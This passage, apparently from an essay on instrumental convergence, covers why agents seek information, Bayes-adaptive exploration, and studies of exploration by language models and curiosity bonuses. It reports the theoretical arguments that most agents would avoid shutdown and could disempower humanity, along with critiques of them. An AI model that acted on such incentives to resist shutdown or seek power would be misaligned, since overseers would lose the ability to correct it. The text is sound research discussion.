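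The random goal is a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney draws this function under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must give an equally likely function, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. Every region of the space of possible functions must have a nonzero probability. The probability of valuing all outcomes equally must be zero, since an agent that did so would have no goals. The agent then maximizes expected utility and picks at random when options tie.

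Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for a ranking of the positions an agent can choose between:

- It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one.
- It is strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely to choose the higher one.
- It is absolutely convergent if a random agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

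Each has to hold for every way of drawing goals that meets the three conditions.

Tarsney's argument about information is similar to Good's. An agent can always ignore what it has learned, so free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to it, and sometimes enlarges it. Tarsney proves that a ranking by this kind of inclusion is weakly convergent, and strictly convergent where the larger set contains something new. He concludes that his results on power also apply to information.

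What this implies depends on the grade of convergence. A fact that affects none of the agent's choices adds no lotteries, so free access to it is only weakly convergent, and every agent is indifferent to it. The road sensor does add lotteries. A trip can end in three ways: the robot gets through on road A, gets stuck there, or arrives by road B. Without a reading, road A gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and road B gives the third for certain. A robot that follows the sensor gets 48%, 8% and 44%, which it could not achieve by choosing between the roads at random. Because the sensor enlarges the set of available lotteries, a random agent is more likely than not to take a free reading.

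But it is not much more likely. Even perfect information about road A helps only an agent that ranks arriving by road B between the other two outcomes. An agent that likes road B best will always take it, and an agent that likes it least will always take road A. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to rank in the middle, so only one random agent in three can use the information. With the 80% sensor, about one in five can use the reading, if each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The rest are indifferent and toss a coin, so about 60% of all agents take the reading when doing so loses them no utility. If it loses them even a tiny amount, all the indifferent agents decline, and fewer than 20% take it.

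Some information helps every agent. Suppose a machine has three buttons with hidden labels, and each button produces a different outcome. Without seeing the labels, an agent has a one in three chance of getting any particular outcome. If it can read them, it can choose the outcome it likes best. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another gains from this, so reading the labels is absolutely convergent, and each such agent would accept a small sacrifice or risk to do it.

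An agent is also more likely to have a use for a fact that bears on many of its choices. Suppose a fact bears on ten choices like the one between the roads, and the agent's tastes in each are independent of its tastes in the others. The chance that it has a use for perfect information at least once is about 98%, compared with 33% for a single choice. An agent that acts for a long time will face many choices it can't yet list, and this is probably the best reason to expect agents with different goals to want general knowledge of their surroundings.

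### When information has a price

If taking a reading drains the battery, an agent can match its route to the reading or arrive with a full battery, but not both. Neither choice then makes available all the lotteries that the other does, so ranking the choices by inclusion gives no answer. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers all possible options can be convergent, even weakly, without further assumptions about which goals are likely.

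His proof compares two positions, shown here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others with 1 in 12. An agent that is easy to please, and dislikes only one outcome, should take the first position, where it is sure to avoid that outcome, rather than face a 1 in 12 risk of it in the second. An agent that is hard to please, and cares about only one outcome, should take the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which position a random agent is likelier to choose depends on how common the two types are, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of agents' goals.

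The same problem arises when an agent chooses between sources of data. A rover with room for one instrument could carry a detector that warns of rare hazards or one that finds rare minerals. An easy-to-please rover would choose the first and a hard-to-please rover the second, so knowing only that a rover wants more information is not enough to predict its choice.

Tarsney acknowledges that real options seldom if ever differ by pure inclusion, since most choices involve trade-offs. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is still informative even though gathering information almost always takes some time or resources. This is a fair defence for an agent that has a lot at stake and can get data easily. It is weaker for an indifferent agent, because using any time or resources would be enough to deter it.

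### Which facts are worth knowing

An agent that wants information wants only some of it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find the facts that could matter by using a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. One node stands for the agent's decision, and one or more stand for its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. In the road example, arrows run from the state of road A to both the sensor reading and the payoff, from the reading to the robot's decision, and from the decision to the payoff.

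A fact has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. One can check whether this is possible by tracing every path between the fact and the payoff. A path through an intermediate step or a common cause is blocked if the agent already observes the variable in the middle. A path through a common effect is blocked unless the agent observes that effect or something further downstream. If every path is blocked, learning the fact cannot raise the agent's expected utility.

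If the robot can see road A directly, for instance, the sensor reading adds nothing, because the state of the road causes both the reading and the payoff. If the robot has only the reading, it may also have a warning light that shows whether the sensor is faulty. The light alone gives no information about the road, but it is worth checking once the robot has the reading, because the reading depends on both the road and whether the sensor is faulty. An agent can therefore want data about its instruments even if its goal doesn't involve them.

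Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a model that predicts applicants' university grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and gender affects neither. By this test, the school is useful for predicting grades, but gender is not. Race adds nothing once the model has the school as an input. An optimal model's predictions will still depend on race indirectly, because race affects which school a student attends.

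The test can prove that a fact has no value to the agent, but it can't prove that a fact is valuable in a particular case. An open path means only that some set of numbers would make the fact worth knowing. The diagram is the same whether road B yields 5 or 9, but the 80% sensor is worth 1 in the first case and nothing in the second. The method also assumes that the agent makes a single decision, that it chooses as well as possible, that its decision does not affect the fact, and that the arrows in the diagram are correct. Choosing a whole policy can count as the single decision, so the method can be applied to many learning systems. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which calls positive value of information an "observation incentive", announces a second part on several actions and agents.

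An agent's goal determines which facts directly affect its payoff, so agents with different goals will generally want to know different facts. Their interests overlap most on facts that influence many other things. For example, whether the power will stay on, or whether the agent's own camera works, can affect the payoff under a very wide range of goals.

### Agents that already have a model of the world

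Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. People also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

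Their goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent must succeed on every goal up to that depth with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, where *δ* is its failure rate. If an action really leads to some state with probability *P*, anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can recover that probability with an error of at most

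> √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a transition probability of 0.6 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the model's error is about 0.23 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate models.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which half it attempts. For example, one could ask a robot to get through on road A either at most *r* times in 100 tries or more than *r* times, and keep raising *r*. If the road is open 60% of the time, a competent robot will switch from attempting "more than *r*" to attempting "at most *r*" when *r* is near 60. The switching point reveals the probability even if that number isn't written in the robot's program.

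The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The agent must have at least two actions and always act the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's condition because they failed completely on some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

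This supports the convergence claim in one respect, because an accurate world model can be used to plan for any well-defined goal. But the theorem is about a single agent that can pursue many goals, while the convergence claim is about many agents that may have only one goal each. A machine that only ever makes paperclips could manage with a patchy model. The theorem also shows what an agent must already have learned, not what it will go on to seek. An agent with a perfect model of an unchanging world that it can fully observe has nothing left to find out. Richens and colleagues do expect agents to have to keep learning as they work wherever nobody can model the environment well enough in advance, and most real environments are probably like that.

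### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Two philosophers have criticized arguments of this kind, mainly those about power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be valuable to have. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. The same objection applies to information. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends improving its mind delays the delivery, and so would an hour of studying road maps.

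Gallow argues that anyone who assumes a very capable machine could gather information with few drawbacks is assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want. That is correct for goals drawn entirely at random. But if a machine has a known task, such as delivering parcels, one can estimate directly how much time and battery charge it would use to gather information.

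Tarsney and Gallow disagree more deeply about what counts as an outcome. In Tarsney's framework, the outcomes in the road example can leave out whether the robot looked at the sensor. Gallow thinks outcomes should record the agent's acts, because agents may care about what they did as well as how things turned out. If an agent has random desires of this kind and makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When further choices follow, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. He also finds that agents are more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

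Taking a reading increases both the number of plans the robot can follow and the number of things left to chance, and these two effects partly cancel. Suppose outcomes record whether the robot asked for a reading, what it showed, which road the robot took and whether road A was open, and that the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. An agent with values drawn this way would take a free reading from the 80% sensor about 53% of the time, a very thin majority. Tarsney's version seems closer to machines built to achieve results, since few designers would make a robot like or dislike sensor readings in themselves. He accepts that an agent might dislike certain acts in themselves, which would rule out absolute convergence, but adds that someone who knows nothing about the agent should think an attraction to those acts equally likely.

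Gallow also describes an evidential agent that cannot commit itself in advance and gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction about itself, much as the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem declines to look inside the opaque box. This example doesn't refute Tarsney's argument, but it shows that the argument depends on the assumption that learning something doesn't change the chances attached to each plan.

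Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that something would help with most goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that the leading arguments for the third claim fail. The argument that most agents would gather data needs only the second claim, so much of his case doesn't affect it. But his example of robbing a bank is still relevant. He could use the money, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also values fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise want a secret and still decline to steal it.

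Thorstad's main technical objection is to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, an agent does better by keeping more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents should then prefer Dreamland to staying active. If sensible agents would see all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will prefer. Similarly, a source that could show a thousand different but irrelevant readings gives an agent many new plans, but the number of plans is no reason to think the agent will want the readings.

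He also argues that what an agent would do with shuffled values is weak evidence of what it will do with its actual values, particularly if training shaped them. This is an objection to every percentage derived from random goals, including 60% and 53%. It is a weaker objection to Good's result about free information, which doesn't depend on counting goals.

### Changing the world instead of learning about it

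An agent that finds its surroundings hard to predict can also change them. *Simplifying the environment*, a short post, proposes that making the environment more predictable, in a way that suits one's goals, is a convergent goal. Factories do something similar when they put a robot behind a fence and deliver every part to it in the same position.

In the original road example, a robot that could keep road A permanently open would get 10 on every trip, compared with an average of 6 without a sensor and 8 with perfect information. The sensor would then be worthless. But making the road predictable is not enough to improve the robot's results. If it blocked road A for good, it would also know the road's state with certainty, but it would get only 5, which is less than it gets without a sensor.

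In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the two strategies compete. A recommendation system that aims for as many clicks as possible can learn what the user likes, or it can show polarizing posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks easier to predict. Their framework treats the second as an incentive to control a variable, which they distinguish from the value of knowing it. An agent usually needs some data before it can simplify its surroundings. The robot, for example, has to find out what blocks road A before it can clear it. Once an agent has simplified its surroundings, it may want less data. Predictions that capable agents will gather ever more data therefore assume that they can't easily arrange their surroundings to need less.

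### Systems outside the argument

A thermostat measures the temperature all day but, like the delivery robot's logging loop, doesn't decide whether to do so. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it, which might seem to make even a thermostat a model. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as orderly as possible must follow a fixed rule, and that calling this rule a "model" is an interpretation.

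For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to fixed policies. A program that looks up its next move in a table doesn't compare the value of gathering information first with the value of acting at once. If its table includes an instruction to check a camera, the explanation lies in whoever or whatever wrote the table. Anyone can describe such a program as maximizing some utility function, but that description gives no reason to expect it to seek information. Richens and colleagues note that even a program that acts completely at random can be described this way.

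Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Such an agent can perform perfectly even if nothing definite can be inferred from its choices about the environment's probabilities. It can still have reason to want data, as in the example of the two roads, where the agent made only one choice and the sensor reading was worth 1.

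The clearest exception is an agent whose best action is the same whatever it might learn, like the robot that repaints road B. It may be as intelligent as any other agent and have excellent sensors. It would still ignore a report on road A, even if getting it used no battery charge, until its task changed or someone built a second road that needed paint.

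## How agents trained only for reward come to gather data

The delivery robot could take a sensor reading before choosing a road, but often an agent can't separate gathering data from doing its task. A robot that has never used a certain street can learn how long it takes only by driving down it, and if the street is slow, the parcel arrives late. Reinforcement-learning researchers call an action exploration when the agent takes it for what it may learn, and exploitation when the agent takes it because it looks best given what the agent already knows.

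Many learning systems explore because a programmer built this in, for instance by having them act at random on 5% of steps or by adding a curiosity bonus. But an agent can explore without either, because exploring sometimes earns more total reward.

### Two slot machines

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of pulls to divide between two slot machines, and each pull pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows that the first machine pays with probability 0.6. It knows nothing about the second, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of paying from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of those probabilities is 0.5, so an agent with only one pull should use the first machine.

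After *w* wins and *l* losses on the unknown machine, the agent estimates the machine's chance of paying as (*w* + 1)/(*w* + *l* + 2). A win on the first play raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

With three pulls, the known machine is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the agent starts with the unknown machine instead, the first pull is worth 0.5. Half the time that pull loses, and the agent uses the known machine for the last two pulls, which are worth 1.2. The other half of the time it wins, and the agent stays for a second pull worth 2/3. If the second pull also wins, the estimate rises to 3/4 and the agent stays again. If it loses, the estimate falls back to 1/2 and the agent switches to the known machine. After a first win, the last two pulls are therefore worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 1.367. Starting with the unknown machine is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367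 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than 1.8.

With four pulls, the order reverses. The three pulls after a first win are worth 2.067, and the three after a first loss are worth 1.8. Starting with the unknown machine is therefore worth 2.433, against 2.4 for the known one.

| Pulls in total | Known machine every time | Unknown machine first, then the best choice each time | Value of what the first pull reveals |
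|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.187 |

The first pull on the unknown machine always earns 0.1 less on average than a pull on the known one, 0.5 instead of 0.6. The last column shows what the agent gains by responding to the result instead of going back to the known machine regardless. This gain exceeds 0.1, making the data worth gathering, only when at least three pulls remain. Over a very long series, the agent can average close to 0.68 per pull, because it will find out which machine is better and use that one for nearly every pull.

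This way of planning is called Bayes-adaptive because the agent treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. Its state includes the wins and losses it has seen as well as the number of pulls left, *n*. If *p* is the current estimate for the unknown machine, the value of the best plan is

> V(*w*, *l*, *n*) = max { 0.6 + V(*w*, *l*, *n* − 1), *p*[1 + V(*w* + 1, *l*, *n* − 1)] + (1 − *p*)V(*w*, *l* + 1, *n* − 1) }

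with a value of zero when no pulls remain. The first expression inside the brackets is for the known machine and the second for the unknown one. The formula contains no reward for learning. A result matters only because it changes the counts, which can change later choices.

An agent trained only for reward leaves many things unknown. When it has four pulls, it never tries the unknown machine again after one loss, even though a machine that pays 90% of the time will fail to pay on its first pull in one game out of ten. The agent never uses its last pull to gather information.

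The exact calculation quickly becomes too large as machines and steps are added, so engineers use shortcuts. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one guess at random from its beliefs about the machines, acts as if the guess were true, and updates its beliefs with the result. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each machine's estimated reward and chooses the machine with the highest total. The allowance is larger for machines the agent has rarely tried.

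### Behaving curiously and being curious

An observer might call the four-pull agent curious for trying the unfamiliar machine. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people use this word for three things. The first is behavior that helps someone understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and concentrating on it until they can explain it. The second is the inner drive that evolution gave humans to behave this way. The third is the value many people place on curiosity for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun.

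Soares thinks that a capable machine will probably need to gather data, but that this doesn't imply it will have a drive to do so or value doing so. Similarly, a machine could avoid trucks without fearing death, because it has worked out that it can't fetch the coffee after one hits it. He doesn't rule out that a machine might have something like a human drive, but he argues that other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The slot-machine agent is a small example of this.

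In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern goes further and asks when a learning system would become curious at all. The comment draws on the thesis of *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and co-authors, that the pursuit of reward can by itself produce the abilities associated with intelligence. On Gwern's reading, curiosity, like any other learned ability, appears if and only if it helps to increase reward in the training environment.

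Most of Gwern's conditions have a counterpart in the slot-machine example. The environment must contain something that training hasn't covered. If the second machine paid at the same rate in every game, training could store the better choice in the agent's parameters, and the agent would have nothing to test. Too much unpredictability also makes exploring useless. If a machine's rate changed at random after every pull, one result wouldn't help the agent predict the next. The agent also needs memory to use the result of the first pull, and enough time afterwards to recover the reward it gave up by exploring. In the example, that requires at least four pulls in total.

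Gwern adds that machines can escape some of the limits that make individual animals curious. An animal can't copy an adult's brain, so each one has to learn afresh, which is how Gwern explains play in kittens. Robots can copy a trained network and pool their experience. Each robot in a large fleet could act on one theory of the world until the robot succeeded or broke down, and the shared model would learn from the outcome. This is Thompson sampling spread over a population, and no single robot would look curious. Machines can also learn from simulations and from records of humans, including videos of people making mistakes.

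Pooling data among copies of an agent mainly changes which of them explore. A hundred copies with three pulls each have 300 pulls between them, so testing the unknown machine is well worth it for the group, but a few copies can do all the testing. Pooling helps only with facts that hold for every copy. A household robot can't learn from other robots' data which cupboard holds the cups in a house that none of them has entered.

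### Testing the conditions

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tests two of these conditions, repetition and memory, with meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early agent of this kind that learned to make one exploratory pull on a set of slot machines with linked payouts and then switch to exploitation.

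Rentschler and Roberts adapted a neural network with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. The agent took the action with the highest estimate and received no bonus for exploring. In one task it chose among three slot machines. In the other it searched for a goal on a grid with holes, and earned more for reaching it sooner. Each set of machines or grid stayed the same for a random number of rounds before a new one replaced it. The table gives average scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best choice from the start scores 1.

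| Average number of rounds before the task changes | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With 30 rounds, Thompson sampling scored 0.61 on the slot machines. The network's score also depended on how much of the record it could read. When Rentschler and Roberts cut this from 1,024 tokens (small units of text) to 32, its slot-machine score fell from 0.70 to −0.05. On the grid, cutting it only to 256 tokens lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

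These results fit the conditions, but they measure exploration mostly through reward. When the task changes after every round, exploring can't raise the score, so a score near zero doesn't show whether the agent stopped exploring or kept exploring without benefit.

Rentschler and Roberts also expected that training would have to credit early actions with the rewards of later rounds. On the grid, removing this credit lowered the score to 0.41. On the slot machines it made little difference, and the agent still varied its choices early on. They attribute this variation to the network's estimates shifting with small details of its record, which produces something like Thompson sampling by accident, but they acknowledge having no theoretical proof. If they are right, an agent can explore without representing the future value of information.

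The training data came from random actions, so the agent did not have to find rewarding behaviour by itself. This is relevant to an objection from another commenter on Soares's post, who expects powerful machines to have curiosity drives by default unless designers make a serious effort to avoid them. The commenter agrees that a superintelligent machine could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but argues that it first has to become that capable. In the commenter's view, curiosity drives speed this up by adding to the reward signal, which lets a system improve its abilities through free self-play.

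The objection is strongest where reward is rare. An untrained network lacks the sensible beliefs and the ability to plan that a Bayes-adaptive agent starts with, and it can't learn from a reward it never reaches. Designers then have a practical reason to add a drive to gather data, though the finished system may not still have it. This also doesn't show how much exploration ordinary reward training produces, and most of the recent evidence on that comes from language models.

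### How well language models explore

A large language model learns mainly by predicting text, so much of its knowledge comes from exploration that people have already done. Developers then often train it further with reward. Once its parameters are fixed, the model can still explore a new situation because its prompt can contain the results of earlier actions. In 2024, several groups found that language models did not explore reliably in slot-machine problems, which researchers call bandits.

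In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 pulls on bandit problems with 10 slot machines. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried only 40% of the machines, and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the models could not write out their reasoning first, all three tried about 25%. The models settled early on the best machine they had seen and hardly tried new ones after about ten pulls.

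Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right machine 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it chose the best machine among those already tried 58% of the time, and the machine with the highest calculated score only 21% of the time.

After further reinforcement learning with reward for the payouts, the share of machines tried by the smallest model rose by 12 percentage points. This is some evidence that reward alone can teach exploration, but the model still explored less well than UCB. Adding 1 point of reward for each untried machine increased the share from about 50% to 70%, as the commenter who favours curiosity drives would expect. The largest improvement came from having the model try every machine once at the start. The largest model then played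 almost as well as UCB, which suggests that it could use the data but did not gather them by itself.

In a bandit task, each pull both earns reward and provides information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their players could press four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Some buttons were blocked in each round. After 2 to 15 presses, which earned nothing, players had to name the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed all 100 of their games averaged about 61%, as did the best models.

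Guiomar and colleagues measured how much of each player's shortfall came from choosing poor presses and how much from drawing poor conclusions. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose its presses worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the available button that seems most likely to be the odd one, rather than to spread presses evenly.

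Models can also settle too early on which agent to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had 50 rounds to hand work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the UCB algorithm mostly used the better agent and occasionally checked the other. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

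More recent models show a similar pattern in scientific work. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and other materials. The researchers looked up the outcome of each proposed experiment in existing data. Each model had ten rounds of 3 to 10 experiments. On average the models did not match the best statistical methods, though they beat them on two of the seven datasets.

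The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time. Yet the models chose experiments with more predictable results than any statistical method did, except one that makes small random changes to the best candidate so far. How strongly the reasoning expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare the choices were. Instructions to explore didn't help, and a tool that estimated uncertainty helped only partly.

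Akke and colleagues then removed the list of earlier results from the prompt but kept the tool, which still learned from those results. The models then chose uncertain experiments about as often as Thompson sampling does. The researchers conclude that the models had meant to explore, but that seeing the earlier results kept their choices close to what they had already tried. But more exploration did not clearly lead to better discoveries, because in some of the datasets, searching close to known good candidates worked well.

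*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't describe current language-model agents as curious, because these agents vary their outputs instead of updating a predictive model as they interact. The paper reserves the word "curious" for systems that keep a model of what they are investigating, improve it from experience, use it to choose actions and retain it for the whole task. The slot-machine agent does all of this with two counts, although it places no value on information in itself. The paper's stricter, open-ended form of curiosity also requires an agent to choose what to predict, which the slot-machine agent can't do.

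### What task rewards teach and leave out

Reward training sometimes makes a model explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The models had up to 100 steps to explore, with no task to complete. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the places, objects and other facts on a checklist, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5%. After Ye and colleagues trained the small model with reward for completing tasks, it found 18.8%.

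An untrained copy of Qwen3-4B received each explorer's notes and then attempted tasks in the same worlds. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Poor exploration can be worse than none, because the model attempting the tasks has to read the notes and may follow irrelevant or misleading details.

Ye and colleagues next alternated training on tasks with training in exploration, which rewarded the model for the share of the checklist it found. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 73.9% of tasks after task training alone and on 77.2% after both kinds of training, or 79.5% if it could explore before starting. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all three worlds, and it supports the view that designers will add exploration rewards because they work.

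An agent gains little from finding data if it then ignores them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the computer environments where models were working. On a set of command-line tasks, the models came across the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50%. In 97.5% of runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, one model saw a description of a command that would return the whole solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%.

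A model might avoid a planted answer because using it looks like cheating, so the low figures don't prove that models tend to ignore unexpected information. But the prompt that got models to use the planted solutions most often on the command-line tasks also gave the best results on the original versions, which had no planted answers. Engländer and colleagues also trained two versions of the same model, one on AppWorld tasks and the other on more varied tasks. The first solved 44.2% of the AppWorld tasks in a single attempt, against 34.5% for the second. With ten attempts, the more broadly trained version did better, at 69.0% against 65.8%. It had also used the planted solutions more often.

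Rewarding a model for a single attempt does little to encourage actions that help only in later attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, therefore trained Qwen3-4B on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection that it could read during the next attempt. Training also gave each action credit for success in later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further on, so a first attempt that failed but helped the second succeed earned 0.6 instead of nothing. Counting later attempts raises the value of trying things out for the same reason as in the slot-machine example.

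With the same number of practice attempts, this method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. In Minesweeper, the model also tried a wider variety of moves than one with ordinary training. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write useful reflections. The gain in Sokoban can't come from uncovering hidden parts of the puzzle, because the whole board is visible from the start.

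## Curiosity written into software as a reward

Designers add a curiosity bonus mainly where the task reward is rare. Suppose the delivery robot earns points only at one address, 20 junctions from the depot, and an untrained policy turns left or right at random at each junction. If only one sequence of turns leads there, the robot will need about a million trips on average (2²⁰, or 1,048,576) to earn its first points. Until then every trip scores the same, so training has nothing to reinforce.

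In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps, and the points can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a player acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million.

A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The general form is

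> total reward = task reward + *β* × bonus

where *β* is a weight chosen by the designer. Researchers call the task reward extrinsic and the bonus intrinsic. An ordinary training algorithm simply adds the two, so the agent learns to seek whatever the bonus formula happens to reward, which may or may not be useful data.

### Ways to calculate the bonus

**Visit counts.** The simplest bonus falls with the number of times *N*(*s*) that the agent has been in state *s*:

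> bonus = 1/√*N*(*s*)

A program can earn a curiosity reward of 1/√*N*(*s*), where *N*(*s*) is the number of times it has visited state *s*. If each state is a street, the first visit to a street earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Some designers use 1/*N*(*s*), which falls faster. Counting works when there are few states, but a camera hardly ever takes the same picture twice, so if each picture were a state, nearly every count would stay at one.

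Researchers therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from similar states. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) does this with coin flips. Each time the system visits a state, it flips a coin that gives +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the result. The network can't predict a fair coin, so its best output is the average of the flips for that state. The square of this average is 1 after one visit and, on average, 1/*N*(*s*) after *N*(*s*) visits to state *s*. Squaring the network's output therefore estimates 1/*N*(*s*) without storing any counts. In practice, the system flips several coins at once to make the estimate steadier.

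Designers also decide whether the counts ever reset. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen, from episodic ones, which reset at the start of each attempt. The robot soon earns almost nothing for the streets around the depot under a global bonus, but under an episodic one it earns the full amount for them again every morning.

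**Prediction error.** In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its own world model. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus is the difference between the prediction and the observation. Deepak Pathak and co-authors made this practical for camera images in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017):

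> bonus = ‖*φ*(*s*′) − *φ̂*(*s*, *a*)‖²

Here *φ*(*s*′) is a short numerical summary of the next image, and *φ̂*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's forecast of that summary from its current state *s* and action *a*. If the agent had to forecast every pixel, it would earn a bonus for watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak and co-authors therefore train the summaries on a second task, inferring an action from the images before and after it. The leaves' movement doesn't help with this task, so the training does little to make the summaries include it. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) reports that agents with this bonus learned to play Super Mario Bros and the shooting game VizDoom without any reward from the game.

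**Random network distillation**, or RND, is the method of Burda and colleagues. It uses two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers, *f*(*s*′). The second learns to copy the first on the observations that the agent collects:

> bonus = ‖*f̂*(*s*′) − *f*(*s*′)‖²

The second network copies these arbitrary numbers well for the kinds of image it has trained on and badly for others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, with a few examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as they added more examples of it.

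**Learning progress.** A second 1991 proposal by Schmidhuber, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and co-authors developed for robots in 2007, rewards improvement instead of error:

> bonus = prediction error before the model's update − prediction error after it

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use the logarithm of the error and train an extra network to estimate how large the old model's error would have been.

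**Information gain.** This bonus measures how far new data move the agent's beliefs about the parameters *θ* of its world model:

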